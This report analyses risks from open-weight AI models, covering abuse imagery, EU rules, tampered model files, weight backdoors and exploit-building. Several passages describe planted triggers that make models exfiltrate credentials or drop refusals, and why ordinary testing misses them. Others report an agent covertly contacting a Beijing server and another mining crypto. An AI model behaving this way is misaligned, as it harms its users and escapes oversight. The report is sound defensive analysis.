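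The provider of a closed model might notice many accounts requesting similar political propaganda, but a developer can't see what people request from a model they have downloaded. The messages still have to reach voters, and social media companies can look for coordinated accounts regardless of which model wrote the posts. Similarly, banks can confirm an unusual payment by calling the customer on a known number, which works against both human and synthetic impostors.

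Criminals can also use sexual imagery for extortion. The IWF fears that gangs will use fake nude images to threaten young people who never sent a real one. This takes little skill and only a public photo. The charity describes it as a risk but does not estimate how often it happens.

### Remedies that work after release

Filtering training data makes a model harder to misuse after release. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even though unfiltered models are already public. This is plausible because offenders value realism, and if newer models are hard to misuse, offenders have to stay with older ones or do more work. The benefit shrinks each time a developer releases a better model without such precautions.

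Hosting sites can make altered models harder to find. In May 2025, new regulations and pressure from payment processors led the main site for adult models to ban models that imitate real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to a general-purpose site, which left some online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The ban slowed and inconvenienced users, but the second site's delay undid part of its effect.

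Payment controls work best against businesses. The IWF has found subscription services that let customers generate abuse imagery, and payment companies can cut these off. Sellers who take only cryptocurrency are harder to stop. App stores can remove apps that undress people in photos, which may deter casual users who would never install a model themselves. But app stores have no control over websites or software on a home computer.

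The charity also gives companies lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so they can block copies whichever model made them. Companies can't use these lists to detect newly generated images.

Criminal law can apply to people who use models privately. Britain now makes it an offence to adapt a model to create child sexual abuse material, or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries up to five years in prison, as Free Press Journal reports. In the United States, prosecutors can charge people who produce AI abuse imagery, but as of March 2026 no federal law explicitly criminalised the models built to make it. One district court had also ruled that the constitution might protect purely private possession. Police also have more difficulty finding offenders without a provider's logs.

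The EU's ban targets AI systems. It comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and applies from 2 December 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out two categories:

- systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person without that person's freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent;
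- systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material as defined in the EU's 2011 directive, subject to a "without right" defence in national law.

A provider breaks the ban only if such output is the system's intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the provisional deal in May covered systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such output, as well as deployers, the organisations and people who use a system. Some edits fall outside the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown.

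The ban clearly covers an app sold for undressing people. Its effect on developers of general-purpose open-weight models is less certain, because many of these models produce such imagery only after somebody else has fine-tuned them. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether such imagery is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the original system. Some EU member states have also not criminalised AI-generated abuse material, and in March 2026 legislators were still negotiating a directive to change that.

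## Tampered and unsafe models in the software supply chain

An open-weight model can also harm the people who run it. Someone may have tampered with the files before users downloaded them, or users may have weakened the model's safeguards through their own changes. Both are security problems in the software supply chain, the series of people and companies whose work goes into a finished product.

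### From the developer to a company's servers

Many people run model files that the original developer never published. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes trying Alibaba's model of that name on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer. The model's 125 billion weights would take up 250 gigabytes at two bytes each. Willison used compressed copies of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes from another company, Unsloth, so he had to trust Unsloth as well as Alibaba.

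People can change a model at every stage of its supply chain. During training, an insider could plant hidden behaviour, or an outsider could plant it in web pages that the developer collects as training text. On a repository such as Hugging Face, someone who steals a developer's password could replace the files, or a stranger could upload altered ones under a similar name. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned copy can add whatever they like. Compression changes nearly every weight, so a deliberate change is hard to tell from rounding. The company that deploys the model connects it to company data and tools, and may fine-tune it again.

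Besides the weights, a model download usually includes a chat template, which arranges a user's messages in the format the model expects. *From discovery to large scale validation*, by the security company Pillar Security, describes tampered templates that add hidden instructions whenever a user's message contains certain phrases. The model behaves normally the rest of the time. Pillar tested this with Fujitsu Research of Europe on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. The tampering doesn't change the weights, so a company that inspects only the weights won't detect it.

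### Files that run malicious code

Opening some model files can run an attacker's code on the computer. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the data. The computer carries out those instructions when it opens the file, and an attacker can add malicious commands to them. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at F5 Labs say attackers have already hidden malicious programs in model files this way. The researchers also warn that a repository's scans don't guarantee a file is safe.

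The newer safetensors format is a fairly good fix for this problem because it holds only numbers and labels, so the loading program has nothing to execute. But some models also come with their own code, which runs only if the user allows it, and storing the weights in a safe format doesn't make that code safe.

Attackers can also tamper with the software around a model. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that a malicious version of Anthropic's coding extension appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor add-ons, on 29 October. It was available to users of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them. The extension installed a key that would let the attacker log in to a developer's machine and opened a hidden connection to the attacker's server. It also sent back the names, but not the values,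 of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. On most Mac and Windows machines, it lacked the administrator rights to switch on remote login.

Claude is a closed model and the attacker didn't need its weights, so companies that avoid open-weight models still face much of this risk. The case also suggests that criminals may have little interest in subtler attacks on weights, because ordinary malware in a popular add-on can reach thousands of developers in half a day.

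### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, a customer's name or a date. Unlike a malicious Pickle file, a model with a backdoor contains no malicious code for antivirus software to find, because the behaviour comes from the model's numerical weights.

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. Its researchers planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and connected the altered copy to Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. The model took the correct action on all 50 normal requests and ran the researchers' command in all 50 cases where the trigger phrase appeared, though these are small samples. In the demonstration, it sent a project's secret credentials to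 a server the researchers controlled. The total cost was under $50, so money would not deter an attacker.

ProjectDiscovery singles out abliterated models, which have been edited to remove refusals, because so many people download them without checking who edited them. People who want such a model often have to trust weights edited by someone anonymous. Criminals who download one to attack someone else could have their own passwords stolen by it.

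In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research tested a less obvious place to hide tampering. Some new models store part of what they have learned in a large internal table and look up entries according to the words in the input. The team changed only the parts of the model that handle this memory. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the changes affected 0.019 per cent of the weights, which is still more than 20 million. The altered model was meant to stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present. The team also tried a simpler attack on a tiny model with 14.2 million weights, which had to choose between five tools.

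| Test | Attack succeeded with the trigger | Attack behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 0% |
| Fogel and colleagues, tiny model | 96.6% | 0.1% |
| Fogel and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on HarmBench | 47.8% | 0.9% |
| Fogel and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on AdvBench | 64.0% | 0.0% |

HarmBench and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests. The team trained a separate altered copy for each, so no single copy achieved both results. The attack worked much less reliably on the full-sized model than on the tiny one.

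Removing refusals isn't much of an attack on someone who runs a model at home, since they could do it themselves. It matters more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, because an outsider who knew the trigger could get past the model's refusals. The result is most useful as a warning about partial checks, since a company that compared only the main network with the original would find no difference. Fogel and colleagues therefore supply a program that checks the memory components before the model loads.

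AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* shows that backdoors don't depend on one vulnerable model. A researcher planted the same backdoor in five major open-weight models and got the same outcome each time. The work explores triggers based on a general concept instead of a fixed phrase, which leave defenders no suspicious string to search for.

No public report seems to describe a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a model people were using for real work. All the cases above are demonstrations by researchers. This is only modestly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to notice, and ProjectDiscovery thinks "almost nothing you run today would notice" one like its own. I would still prioritize defending against malicious files and poisoned add-ons, since attackers have used both.

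### Why good behaviour doesn't establish origin

Two models can give the same answers on every test and still differ in their response to a trigger that the testers never tried. If an unwanted behaviour appears with probability *p* on each test, the chance of missing it in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Running more tests helps when each test has a small but nonzero chance of exposing a problem. With a backdoor, that chance is close to zero unless the test includes the trigger, so a million ordinary tests may reveal nothing.

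Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is any sequence of three, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 31 years. Real triggers can be longer, and they may not be words. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, demonstrates backdoors that respond to the positions of tokens in the input, regardless of the text's content.

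Looking inside the model is more promising. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them, so a tester can sometimes discover the trigger by getting the model to reproduce those examples. When the trigger is present, these models also show distinctive patterns in their output probabilities and in their attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The team built a scanner from these findings, though Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research more cautiously as groundwork for a practical scanner.

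The scanner needs access to the weights, so open models are easier to check in this respect. But it looks for signs left by known kinds of backdoor. An attacker can study the same paper, and a trigger based on position may leave no memorable phrase to recover. Finding a backdoor is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### What a digital signature proves

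In joint guidance published in October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia advised organisations that run open-weight models to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is a record of where a file came from and who has changed it. The main tool the companies recommend for confirming it is a cryptographic signature.

To sign a model, the developer first runs its files through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. The developer then combines the code with a private key that only it holds, and publishes the resulting signature. If *f* is the file, H the hash function and *k* the private key, the signature is

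*s* = Sign(*k*, H(*f*)).

The company that downloads the model calculates H(*f*) for its own copy and uses the developer's public key to check whether *s* matches. If it does, the file is identical to the one the key's owner signed. The test takes minutes and works equally well against every trigger, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It would expose the altered memory in *BadEngram* if the signature covered the whole model. The signature also needs to cover the chat template and any program code.

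A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. The developer may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned text, or deliberately planted harmful behavior, before signing it. Anyone who steals the developer's private key can sign any model. The company also has to get the developer's real public key, or it may check a forged model against the forger's key.

Compressing a model changes its weights, so Alibaba's signature can't match Unsloth's compressed copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Unsloth could sign its own copy and state exactly how it made the copy. If the procedure always gives the same result, a third party could repeat it on Alibaba's signed weights and check that the result matches Unsloth's copy. This would reduce the need to trust Unsloth, but somebody would have to repeat the check for each of the many compressed copies of each model.

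Microsoft and Nvidia want organisations to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. This is sensible, since refusing to run such models would rule out much useful work. The guidance sorts the dangers into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. A bank could assign staff to work through them all, but a ten-person firm will more likely rely on its model host and might do better to ask which signatures the host checks.

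### Safeguards lost by accident

Signatures also don't help when a company accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which can happen even if the training data is harmless. Suppose an insurer trains a model on thousands of claims paired with helpful replies. The training changes the weights to make such replies more likely. None of the examples reward refusing a bad request, so the model can become less likely to refuse one.

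Compression may have a similar effect by rounding the weights. Storing weights between −1 and 1 with eight bits each allows 256 possible values, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.004. With four bits there are 16 values, and the largest error is about 0.067. Methods used in practice divide the weights into small groups to reduce these errors. Most answers stay the same because the best next token was much more likely than the alternatives. Where a model was almost evenly balanced between refusing and complying, a small error could change its response in either direction.

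Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning, merging and compression can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so companies can easily miss the change. An insurer that tests only how well its model handles claims, for example, wouldn't notice it. Tests of the original model don't settle the question either. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking, but an insurer can't assume that its own fine-tuned version would do as well.

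Ordinary testing works well here because nobody is hiding anything. The company can run the same harmful requests and hijacking attempts before and after each change and compare the results. If the safeguards have weakened, it can add examples of good refusals to its training data or choose a milder form of compression.

### Why flaws spread further than corrections

A flaw in a popular base model can spread to products from many unrelated developers. In September 2025, Alibaba said its open models had been downloaded more than 600 million times (Zawya, *علي بابا كلاود" تكشف عن خريطة طريق استراتيجية لابتكارات الجيل التالي*, 2025). If only one download in a thousand led to a lasting installation, that would still be 600,000 installations. Tse and colleagues warn that shared flaws, such as a bias or a weakness to certain attacks, can make many systems fail together. A prompt that hijacks the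 base model has a good chance of working on many of the models derived from it.

Copying a model also copies the flaw, but a correction spreads only if people at each later stage adopt it. If 70 per cent adopt it at each of three stages (publishing modified copies, compressing those copies and using them in companies' products), the correction reaches 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, of the final products.

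Adopting a correction to a model is also harder than installing a software update. The developer's corrected weights don't include the changes a company made by fine-tuning the original model. The company could add its changes to the corrected weights, but the two sets of changes were worked out separately and might interfere with each other. The safe course is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test it again, which many companies will put off if the old version seems to work.

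Companies that rent a model from a host have less to do, since the host can replace a flawed model for all its customers. For those running their own copy, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend protections outside the model's weights, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access and human oversight. A company can update a filter in an afternoon, long before it can get a corrected model. Microsoft and Nvidia also advise watching for newly reported flaws and acting quickly, because attackers read the same reports.

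### Fears about Chinese-made models

These worries are strongest about models from China. The usual fear is that a Chinese developer, perhaps under government pressure, has planted behaviour that steals data or sabotages work. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to the platform's spring 2026 report. In October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

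The most discussed evidence came from the Canadian AI company Cohere on 26 October. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote that it would not use external tools, examined the machine it was running on, and then tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, but it could have succeeded on an ordinary laptop.

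This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. By the formula for missed behaviour, a company that checked 10,000 actions would have at least a 90 per cent chance of not seeing it. But Cohere points out that a service handling 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 attempts in that time.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought it was more likely left over from training, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an Alibaba-affiliated team found an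 agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency during training and opening a hidden connection to an outside computer, without any instruction to do either. The team reported this itself, which suggests it had not planned the behaviour.

Critics also objected to Cohere's method. To investigate the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the rest, which is likely to produce familiar addresses, including Alibaba's. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such a prompt, and it published its logs. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who examined the logs was convinced that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no confirmation of a backdoor or intentional concealment.

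I think the accidental explanation is more likely. The model sent placeholder text that wasn't worth stealing, and a spy would have little reason to choose such an obvious destination. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question because it sells "sovereign" AI to businesses and governments that might otherwise use Qwen. It has also proposed buying AISLE, whose researcher planted the backdoors in five models. These interests don't make the findings false, and others can use the published logs to check Cohere's.

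OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, claims that some Chinese models produce code with significantly more vulnerabilities for US users. It also mentions "sleeper agent" behaviour that certain prompts trigger. A convincing test would give each model the same programming task, change only the details about the user, and compare the results with those of models from other countries. Any difference could be unintentional, since a model may have learned to associate some words with worse code, but the user would still get insecure software.

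Nobody outside these companies can rule out a deliberate backdoor, partly because they disclose so little about training. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company 0 on explaining how it acquires its data. Mozilla's analysis of open releases showed that such secrecy is common elsewhere too. The F5 researchers, who raised the same worry about Chinese models, add that models from Meta, Google and Mistral also have security limitations. The backdoors that ProjectDiscovery and the *BadEngram* team planted in Qwen show what an outsider can do to a popular model after release, so they are not evidence against Alibaba.

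The developer's nationality matters most to governments and defence companies, because foreign states have good reason to target them and they may find even a small chance of sabotage unacceptable. For most other users, a copy altered by an unknown person is probably more dangerous than the developer's original. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang advises treating an open model like any other program from the internet. Allowing the model network access only where its task required it would have prevented the Qwen upload, whether or not the upload was intentional.

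## Whether security work keeps pace with capability

Defenders keep pace with a new AI capability if they finish protecting against it before anyone can download a model that has it. Write *L* for the lag between a closed model and an open-weight one of similar ability, and *D* for the time defenders need to deploy a protection, counted from the closed model's release. The period of exposure is then

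*E* = max(0, *D* − *L*).

UK AISI put the lag for hacking at 4 to 7 months, so a protection that takes 9 months to deploy would leave 2 to 5 months of exposure. Its estimate for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, which would have left 0 to 3 months of exposure for the same protection. Defenders who worked as fast as before would therefore be exposed for about two months longer.

This recurs because closed developers keep releasing stronger models. If a dangerous new capability appears every *k* months and *E* is shorter than *k*, people are unprotected against at least one capability for *E*/*k* of the time. For example, with a new capability every 6 months and 5 months of exposure to each, they are unprotected five sixths of the time. If *E* is longer than *k*, the exposure never ends. A hospital or a software company can't change *k* or *L*, so it can reduce its exposure only by changing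 *D*.

### How long patching takes

The 9 months above were an assumption. For hacking, *D* includes the time needed to find a flaw, write a fix, ship it and get people to install it. The best data cover installation.

Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Part of the study tracks flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already used by attackers. SecurityWeek reports how long organisations took to patch these flaws and what share they patched, and IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports how many each organisation faced.

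| Flaws on CISA's list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number a typical (median) organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Share that organisations fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to patch fully | 32 days | 43 days |

The 43-day median probably understates how long these flaws stay open. If organisations left about three quarters of them at least partly open, the median can't cover them all, and presumably covers only those that were fully patched.

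Multiplying the first two rows gives about 4.2 flaws patched per organisation in both years, while the number left open rises from about 7 to about 12. The estimate is rough because the medians and the shares may not describe the same organisations, and Security Point Break reports that patching activity increased in 2025. Still, it suggests that the need for patching is growing much faster than the capacity to do it. Exploited flaws also became the most common way into a victim's systems, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches according to Tenable, which sells software for managing such flaws.

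Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures "time to exploit", the time from a patch's publication to the first observed attack (xm4ch1ne, 2026, *The find-fix asymmetry*). A negative number means that attackers were using the flaw before a patch existed. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 days for 2025.

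The same subtraction works for a single flaw. If attacks begin 7 days before the patch comes out and the organisation installs it 43 days after, exposure lasts 50 days. This is only a rough estimate, because the 7 days is an average and the 43 days is a median from a different sample. Mandiant's average also covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and attacks on previously unknown flaws lower it.

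Much of the decline in the time defenders have to fix flaws came before AI models were any good at exploiting them, although Verizon's announcement blames attackers' use of AI for "shrinking the window for defense from months to mere hours". AI may have contributed recently. xm4ch1ne compares Mandiant's figures with repair times from the security-testing company Edgescan and finds that attackers became faster than defenders around 2020. Edgescan's repair times for serious flaws in web applications have stayed at roughly 48 to 76 days. All of these data predate Mythos Preview and the open models that followed it, so capable open models have added to an existing shortfall.

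Some systems never get the patch. According to Claw Times, Edgescan found that companies with more than 1,000 employees never fix 45 per cent of their vulnerabilities. This is a secondhand account from a weak source, so the exact figure deserves little trust. For a system that is never patched, *D* is infinite, and a longer lag only postpones the exposure. Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) argues that patching alone cannot close the gap, which is true of these systems. Their owners need protections that don't depend on a patch, such as disconnecting a machine from the internet.

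### Attacks built from published fixes

A patch can help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before they ship it to users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong. The period between publication and delivery is called the patch gap. Few people used to have the expertise to work out an attack in that time.

Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. For each version of Firefox, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing per version. The whole research effort on Firefox cost more than $100,000,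 partly because the team had to build a realistic test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first attack.

Firefox now ships updates every week. If a fix waits a full week to ship and an attack takes 12 to 48 hours to build, the attack works on every user for 5 to 6.5 days. After that, it still works on users who postpone the update.

In addition to the fixes, every attack on the most recent versions used a separate, unpublished flaw to get around Firefox's normal protections. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, closed that flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The team used about $100,000 of computing without producing a working attack on Chrome, but thinks better prompts or a stronger open model might change that. It makes no claim about whether open models favour attackers overall.

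They advise keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to users faster, and not publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. None of these steps needs a better AI model, but they get harder as the number of fixes grows, and programmes that help defenders find flaws increase that number.

### Whether open models have caught up with Mythos Preview

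Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put the first comparable open-weight model between early August and early November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the start of September, a little under five months after the announcement.

GLM-5.3 built browser exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and Fasano and colleagues concluded that models like Mythos "have now arrived" as open weights. Many people had expected this to take longer. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quoted Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep as saying of Mythos's ability to generate exploits that "nothing open-weight is close to that". Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August.

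The match doesn't extend to hacking as a whole. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's broader index, which, counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement, is between mid-January and mid-February, before Mythos Preview existed. Mythos was also better at long attacks than any open model with a published result on the same tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos finished UK AISI's 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, against one in ten for Kimi K3, and that it finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten.

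The four-to-seven-month estimate was right for building exploits but is unconfirmed for complete attacks on networks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just inside the predicted period. Ament and colleagues noted that early figures on Moonshot's site suggested the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws, but a developer's benchmark scores are not enough to settle the matter.

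If a typical organisation takes 43 days to install a patch, software makers had to ship fixes by about 20 July for it to be protected when GLM-5.3 became available. That left them 15 weeks from the announcement of Mythos to find a flaw, fix it and ship the fix. This is achievable for a browser maker with access to Mythos, but much harder for a volunteer project without it.

### Programmes that give defenders a head start

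Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, it began with a group of large companies and "over 40" other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but these discoveries protect people only once they install the fixes.

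OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar purpose. GPT-5.6 scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and SC Media reports that OpenAI reserves the model's strongest defensive functions for vetted Daybreak members. Both companies can therefore sell the public a weaker or more restricted service while defenders use the full one.

Z.ai objects to this arrangement, arguing in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, and that a few closed providers should not control the technology. It said it would start an "Open Source Shield" initiative to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to its model. Z.ai gains customers from this argument, and publishing the weights gave attackers the same access. But it is right that a programme with a few dozen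 members leaves out most of the people who maintain software.

The difference in access matters because some models miss more flaws than others. According to The Decoder, the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the source code. Glasswing members checking their own code have the source, so they get the larger reduction. Outsiders had to rely on weaker models or wait for other people to provide fixes.

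Small teams could still do some security work cheaply in July. Semgrep tested models on a common flaw in which a website fails to check whether a user may see the record they request. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that combines missed flaws with false alarms, against 37 per cent for the best Claude model tested, Opus 4.6, and cost about 17 cents per flaw found. GLM-5.2 would have been less useful for finding flaws that require long reasoning.

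### What the money buys

The sums that companies and governments announce for AI security look large, but few of them measure the same thing.

| Spending | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Developing one leading model | hundreds of millions of dollars | Mostly computing and staff, for a single model |
| Glasswing credits | $100 million | Free use of Mythos |
| Glasswing donations | $4 million | Cash |
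| Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic | Public money and company commitments |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare because both are mainly spending on computing for large models. Glasswing, one programme for defenders, is worth perhaps a fraction of what it costs to develop one model. Even this comparison overstates Glasswing's relative size, because running a model for customers presumably costs Anthropic less than the price it charges them, and because a developer's total spending includes data centres, failed experiments and several models at once.

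The credits pay for finding flaws and, when a model is good enough, drafting fixes, but it takes cash donations to pay a maintainer to check a report, test a fix on old hardware or answer angry users when an update breaks something. Glasswing offers 25 times as much in credits as in cash, while the Verizon figures suggest that organisations fall behind on repair.

In some open-source projects, reports of flaws have grown faster than repairs. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes bug-report programmes that closed because they couldn't handle the volume, including the one for cURL, a data-transfer tool, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. CIS compares this to an economy in which prices rise but output doesn't. A grant to hire another maintainer might shorten the queue of repairs, while paying people more to report flaws would only lengthen it.

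The budgets of government institutes are hard to classify as either security or capability spending. UK AISI tests models and publishes its findings, which helps others decide what to protect, but testing doesn't fix vulnerable systems. Capability spending is also hard to classify, because it contributes to defence as well. Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 gave the same skills to attackers and to any security team that downloads the model. It would be wrong to count all of that spending as money against safety, or to count half of it as money for safety.

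Even complete spending data would be a poor measure of protection, because the cost of preventing an attack doesn't depend in any fixed way on the cost of carrying it out. An attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 once the setup existed. Waiting to publish a fix until it is ready to ship might prevent that attack for almost nothing. Protecting a hospital that runs obsolete equipment, however, could require replacing the equipment. The time people take to install a fix, and the share who ever install it, are more direct measures of protection.

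Özcan and colleagues want developers of open models to "match their commitment to releasing models with equal commitment to making them safe". This is a reasonable demand, but it concerns safeguards inside models, and people can often remove those safeguards. Protections outside the models still need funding.

### Theories of adaptation

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains why capabilities spread while the leading developers keep their lead. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same money buys a better model each year. More developers can then afford any given capability (the "access effect"). Every developer can also do more with its budget (the "performance effect"), so those with the most money can still reach new capabilities first.

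A simplified formula shows the access effect. If reaching a capability costs *C* at first, and the cost falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer with a budget *B* can afford it after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *g*

years. If the cost falls to a third each year, a developer with a tenth of the original budget has to wait about 2.1 years. A lag that long would give defenders plenty of time.

Actual lags are much shorter. Kimi K2.5 almost matched GPT-5 five months later with about one eleventh of the computation, according to a partly speculative estimate by Epoch AI. If efficiency gains alone explained this, the computation needed to reach a given score would have to fall more than 300-fold a year. More likely explanations are that followers learn from leaders, by distillation or by reading their papers, or that GPT-5 used more computation than its score required. Either way, a leader's larger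 computing budget gives defenders less time than efficiency gains alone would suggest.

Pilz and his co-authors concluded that leading developers should look for dangerous capabilities in their models and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for those capabilities to become widely available. Glasswing follows the first recommendation fairly closely.

The second is the subject of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and colleagues. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. A society can make harmful use less likely, stop it from doing damage, or limit the damage afterwards. In a browser attack, criminal penalties may deter some people, quick updates stop the attack from working, and a bank limits the loss by cancelling stolen passwords. A country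 that is bad at one of these can partly compensate with the others, but the exposure formula leaves this out.

They also describe a three-step cycle in which society assesses a risk, develops responses and puts them into practice. *D* is the time the cycle takes. Testing institutes can shorten the first step. Özcan and colleagues suggest linking these institutes with bodies that already watch particular dangers, such as the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and NATO's Cyber Defence Centre, so that each learns about new threats sooner. The patching figures suggest that most of the delay in cybersecurity comes in the third step, where such links would help less.

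In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use this time to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread for good. Her argument doesn't depend on a long buffer, but a shorter one leaves less time to prepare. A protection that takes half a year to deploy would be ready in time with a buffer of 6 to 10 months, but might not be with one of 4 to 7 months.

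### Where a head start runs out

Some people think defenders will manage because the strongest closed models will always be far ahead of open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, made this case in an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026). He thought an open equivalent of a leading model from early 2027 might appear in 2028. He expected that by then far more capable systems would probably discover a terrorist group using it, and could limit the damage if they didn't. He added that he was not confident.

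The essay objects that this plan requires surveillance of almost everyone who uses open models, which no government has set up and few people openly want. It also points out that the risks are arriving before the systems meant to contain them. The second objection is stronger for the next few years, since it holds even if such systems eventually exist.

Firefox offers a small test of the idea. By April, Anthropic had a model that could find flaws in every major browser, and better closed models followed over the summer. GLM-5.3 still broke into six successive versions of Firefox in September and October. The same effort failed against Chrome. A head start may have helped both browsers, but it did not guarantee the safety of either.

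A head start most clearly falls short for organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. In The Next Web, Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Both can be right, because a filter that Hugging Face builds can protect everyone who installs it, but a hospital may need months to approve, test and install it, and attackers can try something else in the meantime.

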